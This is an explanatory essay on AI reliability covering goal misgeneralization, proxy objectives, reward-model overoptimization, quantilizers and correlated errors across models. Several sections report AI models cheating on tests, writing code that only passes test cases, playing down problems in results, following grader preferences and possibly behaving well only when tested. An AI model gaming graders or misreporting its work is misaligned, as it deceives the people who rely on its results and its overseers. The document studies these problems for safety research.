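Hadshar found in 2023 that every known example of goal misgeneralization came from a demonstration, and she found no evidence of real-world harm. She suggested this is because a badly wrong goal often shows up as poor performance, and developers are unlikely to deploy a system that performs poorly. This is a good argument about crude cases such as the CoinRun agent, whose wrong goal would have been clear to the first tester who moved the coin.

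But that agent also performed well on every level that resembled its training, so tests protect only against failures in the situations they cover. Language models may also detect the difference between a test and ordinary use. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that learned to behave safely in response to superficial cues such as writing style, rather than learning any principle of safety. Højmark and colleagues add that a model that aims to satisfy graders may score highly on a safety test because the test also has a grader.

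Hadshar also doubted that researchers can know which goal a system has learned, if any, because they can observe only its behavior. Langosco and colleagues faced this problem with CoinRun, where both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" would explain what they saw. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates how good each situation is gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall. So even in this simple agent, the behavior and the value estimates suggested different goals.

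Hadshar's claim that only behavior is observable no longer holds, because researchers can now look inside models to some extent. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from harder ones, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader changes its behavior. This is still far from being able to read a model's goals directly.

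Some remedies would make a system both more reliable at the intended task and safer. One is more varied training, as with the coins. Shah and colleagues also discuss keeping several goals that fit the training data and deferring to a person when those goals conflict. An agent that considered both "delete inactive records" and "delete records nobody needs" could find that the two rules give different answers for the pension records, and ask a person what to do. But many goals fit any finite set of examples, so an agent that required them all to agree might ask about nearly everything.

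## Stronger optimization of an imperfect objective

The CoinRun agent earned rewards for exactly what its designers wanted and still learned something else. Designers often cannot reward what they want, because they have no way to measure it. A video site that wants satisfied viewers can only count the minutes they watch, and a programmer who wants correct code can only run some tests. Rewarding a measurable stand-in instead of the intended goal is called goal misspecification, and the stand-in, such as watch time or a passed test, is called a proxy objective.

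A system can be extremely reliable at raising its proxy, but this is useful only if the proxy and the real aim keep improving together as optimization gets stronger. An old worry, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI, optimization is a search for behavior that scores higher, and the search is stronger if it covers more kinds of behavior or goes on for longer. When it finds a way to score well that the designers did not intend, researchers call the result reward hacking.

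### What an incomplete objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U(s)$ in a state $s$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. A machine receives an objective that includes only $J < L$ of the attributes, and it keeps changing the state to score higher on that objective for as long as it can.

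Their example is a site that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue $a$, quality of engagement $b$, diversity of content $c$ and the well-being of the community $d$. Utility is the sum $a + b + c + d$, and the limit on resources is $a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 \leq 100$. The proxy includes only $a$ and $b$, which are easier to measure. Suppose the site begins with little revenue and a healthy community (the starting values here are invented). Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the machine raises $a$ and $b$ equally while taking equally from $c$ and $d$.

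| $a$ and $b$, each | $c$ and $d$, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first. After the second row, further optimization does harm, even though the proxy keeps rising. A weaker system that got stuck halfway would have left everyone better off.

The general theorem assumes that, for every $u$, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, optimizing any incomplete proxy by any method eventually lowers utility to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some $u$, harm is no longer guaranteed. Diminishing returns make compactness intuitively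 plausible, because each further gain in revenue is worth less and requires giving up more of something else.

Harm can be unlimited only if something people value can get worse almost without limit. In the table, attributes cannot fall below zero, so utility never drops below 14.14. The model also assumes that every attribute draws on the same resources, so it does not cover cases where pursuing the objective also improves the omitted value, as when clearer writing brings a site more readers and informs them better. The theorem guarantees that a turning point exists but does not locate it, so it cannot show that any particular system has passed it.

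Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged. Gains in the proxy are then real gains, but someone has to know what the omitted attributes are. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it always covers whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, so a faster optimizer needs more frequent correction even if its objective is no worse. If the machine can be wasteful, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately, since it might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy.

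An objective can be wrong even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a proxy that gives a little credit for a useful intermediate step. Suppose reaching the real goal earns $M$, but the agent must then wait 100 time steps before it can earn anything again. Pursuing the goal then earns about $M/100$ per step. If the proxy gives $M/20$ for every step spent at the intermediate stage, staying there forever earns five times as much, so the best possible optimizer of this proxy never reaches the goal.

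### Abrupt changes in simulated agents

For some years, the main evidence that capable agents exploit bad objectives came from simulations. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxy rewards in four settings: highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them by a "true" reward that the agents never saw. As they enlarged the agents' neural networks 100- to 10,000-fold, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly at a certain size because the agents began behaving in a different way.

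In the traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, which can produce a higher average. Suppose 20 cars slow from 60 to 50 miles per hour to let one car in, so the average over all 21 is 50. If the car stays stopped on the ramp and the others keep driving at 60, the average is about 57, but the stopped car never finishes its commute.

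The pandemic case is more debatable. The proxy counted public health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted political consequences, and the public might resent restrictions without visible signs of infection. One could argue that this was the better policy, and the result depends on how heavily the researchers chose to weigh politics.

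In most of the cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation beforehand would have reassured a designer. But four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded an agent for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks steered better, lived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised both the proxy and the true reward. (Some agents also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.) Another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, was harmless as networks grew but harmful when training went on for longer. So different ways of strengthening optimization can have different effects, even with the same flawed objective.

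### Where the true reward peaks

Companies commonly train language models by collecting human judgments about which of two answers is better, training a reward model to predict those judgments, and then optimizing the language model against the predictions, which serve as a proxy for the judgments themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this optimization goes too far. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, optimized against those proxies, and tracked the gold score.

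They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To measure the amount of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gains in gold score fit two simple curves:

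$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial benefit of optimizing, and $\beta$ is the rate at which that benefit erodes. The best-of-$n$ curve, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The curve for reinforcement learning probably does not hold for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero.

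Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives the point where the true reward is highest:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The gain at the peak is $\alpha^2/4\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. It falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, for example, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers, and the gain there is one standard deviation of the gold score. The gain would vanish only with about 24 million answers, so with these numbers, sampling too many answers is more likely in practice to waste effort than to erase the gain.

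A better proxy makes the peak higher and moves it farther out. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger, and halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the best-of-$n$ peak and its height. Before the peak, a system that is better at raising its score is also better at doing what people want.

Random noise in the proxy would not explain why the curve turns down. If the proxy were the true score plus random noise, some of the optimization would select for lucky noise, so the true score would rise less than the proxy, but it would still rise. With normally distributed scores and as much variation in the noise as in the true score, half of every increase in the proxy would be real. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the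 reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops being useful. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

They also found that a larger language model did not overoptimize faster, though the traffic results might suggest it would. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger one gained less from optimization because it started out better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

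Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that skip the reward model and train directly on human preferences. Correcting for length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, another case where capability helps.

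Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

Optimizing beyond $K \approx \log M$ risks exploiting the proxy's errors without adding real gains. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons fit the predicted dependence on data very closely. Because the limit grows logarithmically, it rises slowly. Taking the formula at face value, 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%.

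Fresh data can also help if developers split the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each. Gao and colleagues calculate that the final reward then rises by $\beta d \log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same from round to round. This resembles the advice to keep revising the proxy. However, all of these experiments treat the gold model as the truth, so they leave out human judges' own errors, such as preferring an answer that merely looks right.

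### What reinforcement learning selects for

Much of today's training uses graders that run tests or check answers automatically, and a passed test is a proxy too. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely write code that works only for the test cases, train on the test data or play down problems in their results. These could be narrow habits, or a model could have learned to work out what a grader will reward and do that. The second possibility is more worrying because the behavior would carry over to grader flaws the model has never encountered.

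The study of OpenAI's o3 by Højmark and colleagues bears on which of these happens. Besides the promise-breaking test, they used coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. This time the invented documents described the preferences of a grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more often when it conflicted with anyone else's. Behavior changed comparatively little when, for example, users and EU law disagreed. So the training seems to have increased the influence of graders in particular, not of authorities in general. On some of the tasks the increase was small or uncertain.

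A similar comparison used models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Preferring the grader's quotation marks is harmless in itself, but the results show that models that learn to cheat can also become more broadly sensitive to whatever earns reward.

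Recent theory borrows from population genetics to explain how such tendencies spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy model to illustrate that a trait can become more common without affecting reward if it tends to occur with something that does, though a trait that never appears cannot spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical version that predicts how common a behavior will become from how often it occurs before reinforcement learning and how much better than average it scores.

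More optimization strengthens whatever the grader rewards, including honesty if the grader can recognize it. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of attempts, and the grader rewards cheating enough to double its odds every 100 batches of training. After 1,000 batches, the odds have grown about a thousandfold, and the model cheats 91% of the time. If the grader instead penalizes cheating, the rate falls toward zero in the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that changes in the reward suppressed misbehavior about as much as its equation predicted.

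*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, sufficiently diverse training would make reasoning about reward dominant even if the system started out very unlikely to do it. A reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so breadth of transfer alone can't distinguish the two. If the hypothesis is right, it complicates the advice to vary an agent's training so that it learns the intended goal, because variation would remove crude proxies, like reaching the end of the level, but favor a proxy that fits every graded task.

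### Do more capable models cheat more?

If stronger optimization simply made reward hacking worse, the newest and most capable models ought to cheat the most. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, has measured how often models cheat. It counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. An automated monitor reads each run, and because it misses some cases, the rates are lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives figures from the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model:

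| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

With this many runs, the differences among the three GPT models could easily be chance, so they don't show that cheating rises with each release. In the coding experiment of Liang and colleagues, the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, cheated least when it had no notes. Rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the table is unremarkable, but Højmark and colleagues mention that the evaluation group METR recorded a higher cheating rate for it than for any other public model tested in the same agent setup.

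This evidence counts against any simple rule that more capable models cheat more. It does not rule out the narrower claim that optimizing a fixed proxy harder, with everything else held constant, may eventually lower the true reward. The objective changes between successive models because developers repair their graders, penalize cheating and train for honesty, so a new model may be a stronger optimizer of a better proxy. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI attributes cheating in large part to how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just to raw capability. Comparing different companies' models cannot separate the effects of training from those of capability.

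Capability may also reduce cheating directly, since a model that can solve a problem honestly has less to gain from a shortcut. If this is the main reason cheating rates have not risen, strong models should cheat more on tasks that are too hard for them, and a test made of tasks they can solve would not reveal it.

A low cheating rate may also overstate a model's safety for two other reasons. As with other safety tests, a model that aims to satisfy graders may behave well only because the test has a grader. The rate also leaves out severity, as the rupture rate did for the pressurized tank. A model that cheats a tenth as often is safer only if its average incident is less than ten times as bad, and nobody seems to have published that comparison. It seems likely that stronger optimization makes errors in the objective more harmful, but that developers can offset this by removing the errors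 they detect.

### Limiting optimization with quantilizers

A designer can limit how hard a system pursues its objective instead of perfecting the objective. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this, the "quantilizer", while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer needs a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as those a competent person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by the proxy objective, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random according to their original weights, whereas an ordinary maximizer would always take the top action.

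The safety guarantee follows from one observation. If the trusted distribution gives an action the probability $\gamma(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most $\gamma(a)/q$, because it throws away the rest of the distribution and scales up what remains. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \leq \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

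Suppose a trusted person would cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, and $q$ is 0.01. In the worst case, the flawed proxy ranks every catastrophic action in the top 1%. Catastrophic actions then make up one ten-thousandth of that top 1%, so the quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most once in 10,000 decisions. A maximizer would cause one every time if its proxy ranked such an action first. The quantilizer's bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are catastrophic or what is wrong with the proxy. MIRI reports that quantilizing is optimal among all strategies that give this guarantee.

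Developers more often limit the KL divergence from an earlier version of the model, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a consensus recipe. This gives much weaker protection against rare disasters. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of at most $\log 100$, about 4.6, but a system constrained only by that same divergence limit could take the one-in-a-million catastrophic action about 38% of the time. The quantilizer limits the probability of each action separately, while a divergence limit constrains an average over all actions, so a system can stay close to the earlier model on most actions and depart sharply from it on one.

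Quantilizing limits performance. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1% averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the trusted mean, which is good but not superhuman. The limit on how much a quantilizer can raise an action's probability also applies to brilliant actions. If a trusted researcher would find a cure once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer would find it at most once in ten million. Lowering $q$ allows better performance but weakens the safety guarantee by the same factor.

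The guarantee weakens with repeated use. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the trusted person in the example has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 63%. The guarantee is weaker still when harm takes several steps. If a disaster requires three unusual orders in a row, and a trusted person would give each one once in a thousand times, the person gives all three once in a billion times. A quantilizer that chooses each order separately could give each one up to 10% of the time, and so all three once in a thousand times, which is a million times as often. Applying the method once to complete plans limits the increase to a factor of 100, but the top 1% of human plans for a long project may be only somewhat better than good human work.

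The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution. It is empty for any harm that the distribution causes with a probability of $q$ or more, because dividing that probability by $q$ gives a limit of 100% or higher. *When to use quantilization* suggests that the method might work anyway, because a teacher may forget to penalize some possible failures but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. The proxy would then handle common errors, and the trusted distribution would keep out the bizarre ones. This seems reasonable for familiar work but is harder to apply to tasks that no person has done, because nobody knows what a trusted person would do.

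What counts as bizarre can also change. MIRI considered whether a quantilizer might hand its task to a maximizer, and answered that it would avoid doing so if the trusted distribution made such delegation very unlikely. That was a safe assumption about human behavior in 2015. Many competent people now routinely give difficult tasks to powerful AI agents, so a distribution based on their behavior would make delegation an ordinary choice. The quantilizer's limit would then offer little protection against what the agent did next.

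## Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

The quantilizer could have a 63% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 decisions if each decision goes wrong independently. Other AI systems also do the same job thousands of times, but their errors are often not independent. A model may make the same mistake every time it is asked a certain question, or it may answer that question correctly on one occasion and incorrectly on another.

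A system is consistent if it gives the same outcome each time it repeats a task. People usually want this from a machine, but a consistent system can make the same error every time. Such errors may be harder to notice and cancel out than those of an erratic system.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The repeating system always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong. The scattering system has a one-in-ten chance of getting any question wrong, independently on each attempt. Testing the systems once on each question gives both the same score.

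Now suppose a user asks every question five times and takes the majority answer. The repeating system gives the same answer all five times, so it is still wrong on 10% of questions. The scattering system is wrong only if at least three of its five attempts fail, which has a probability of

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.9%.

Voting helps the scattering system because each of its attempts is usually right. If a system is right only 40% of the time on some question, voting makes its answers more consistent but less accurate. A majority of five attempts is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

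### The Princeton reliability metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to build twelve metrics for AI agents. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, group the metrics into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources |
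| Robustness | How much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
| Safety | How often an agent violates constraints, and how severe the violations are |

They use "reliability" for all of this, which is broader than the probability of meeting a specification. They also designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, with an odd result for outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share $p$ of its runs, that task contributes

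$$(2p - 1)^2,$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of these contributions over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 1 again if it always fails. The repeating system therefore scores a perfect 1, and the scattering system scores 0.64 over many runs. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, although it is completely unreliable at its job. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent with an accuracy of 16.7% has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent with an accuracy of 79.1%.

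Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the others. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

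Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They handled broken tools well, but rewording an instruction still caused many of them to fail. Newer models' confidence matched their success rates more closely, but on GAIA it was not noticeably better at distinguishing the tasks they failed from the ones they solved.

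Larger models were generally more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. A small model can also score well on outcome consistency by failing the same hard tasks every time, so this finding is weak evidence that small models are more dependable.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety. The safety score is

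$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

which multiplies frequency by severity, like the calculation for the pressurized tank. The researchers kept it separate because averaging would hide rare disasters, such as those of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere cannot make up for it.

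This is a sensible choice, though the safety score has a milder form of the same weakness. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25 and the worst have a severity of 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits the worst kind in 1%. Recent models violated constraints less often than older ones, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. However, a language model judged the violations, so any mistake it makes repeatedly would distort every agent's score. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue a goal its user does not want.

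### Common-cause failure

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating its parts. A common-cause failure is a single event or defect that disables several of the duplicates at once. The three-sensor vote in the chemical plant missed only 0.03% of emergencies because the sensors erred independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from something all three share, such as a blocked pipe. The vote then misses about 0.12% of emergencies, four times as many. Adding more sensors on the same pipe would not bring the figure below 0.1%.

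Software has the same problem. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

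Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. An engineer who multiplies two tiny failure probabilities together is therefore relying on independence that nobody has verified.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The failures came from a few kinds of bug that recurred in programs by different agents, and most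 of these traced back to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Because all the agents worked from the same specification, using another company's model did not remove this source of shared failures.

Voting still helped a great deal. It cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. About two-thirds of all possible trios never failed. But a designer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have calculated from their failure rates that the average trio would fail less than once.

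*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

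### How often models make the same mistake

Many companies now have one language model check another or have several vote. A short formula shows how much shared error weakens such a vote. Suppose each of $N$ voters is right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between two voters' results is $\rho$. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

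$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With independent voters, $\rho$ is zero and the variance shrinks toward nothing as $N$ grows. With any fixed positive correlation, it never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. The panel is therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent voters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94%. When all nine agreed,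 they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

This study counted the majority choices of 100 people as the correct answers. Those people disagreed on many items, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable alternative readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth about twice as many votes as the models.

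Other studies measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This weakens the case for expecting better models to be better at checking each other, although they also make fewer errors.

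*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was often wrong on them.

Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no method of picking among models' answers, even choosing the best model for each question, can succeed when all the models are wrong. In a test of 67 models, all of them missed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics benchmark, more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key could account for some of them.

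How much can a designer gain by choosing models that differ? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, 4.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 10% if their errors coincided completely. Among the 15 models in the study, the checkers' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family. Under one method of reading the models' judgments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only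 from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that rate rose slightly.

Choosing models by how differently they behave works somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. They gave 0.2 fewer per 100 questions on grade-school mathematics and 4.3 fewer per 100 on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, where they also left more questions unanswered.

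Designers can also adjust the number of votes they require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models the shared errors of 28 language models and uses the result to set the voting threshold when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. This reduces the expected loss, but it cannot catch an error that every model makes.

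### Millions of users, one model

Most people who use a language model rely on a single answer rather than a vote among several, and millions of others rely on answers from copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 banks each use an AI system that has a 1% chance per day of wrongly blocking payments. If the systems err independently, about ten banks have trouble on a typical day, and their customers can manage. If all the banks use copies that share the same error, all 1,000 stop making payments at once on about one day in 100.

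The average number of blocked banks per day is ten in both cases. If an error harms only the person who relied on it, and the harms add up, shared errors are no worse on average than scattered ones. Shared errors are worse when society can absorb isolated failures but not simultaneous ones. They also help attackers, because a trick that works on one copy may work on all of them.

In hiring, another kind of harm occurs when every firm rejects the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used a single model that ranked applicants identically, 75% would get none, because every firm would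 interview the same quarter. Each firm interviews a quarter of applicants in all three cases, so it might see nothing wrong with its own results.

Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that shared rankings can benefit applicants on average. The firms still hire about as many people, and applicants with several offers can choose the job they like best. But applicants whom the common model underrates are worse off.

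### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which kind of error will dominate as AI systems improve. A system could fail by consistently pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, or it could fail by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no stable goal. The researchers separate the two with a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

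Bias is how far the system's average behavior is from the target, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{Error incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}.$$

On a pass-or-fail question with failure rate $f$, the squared bias is $f^2$ and the variance is $f(1-f)$, which sum to $f$. The scattering system has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error incoherence is 90%. The repeating system has no variance, so its error incoherence is zero. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a decomposition based on KL divergence, and two other versions gave similar results.

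They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on several kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
- software repairs, which they scored by the unit tests each solution passed (SWE-bench)
- questions about risky attitudes, such as a desire to survive, in multiple-choice and open-ended form

Unless they noted otherwise, they collected at least 30 samples per question, because nobody can separate bias from variance with a single answer.

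The most robust finding is that, on every kind of task, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning for that question. Errors were markedly more incoherent in the longer runs, although accuracy was similar in both groups. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and it made errors slightly less incoherent for every model except Sonnet 4.

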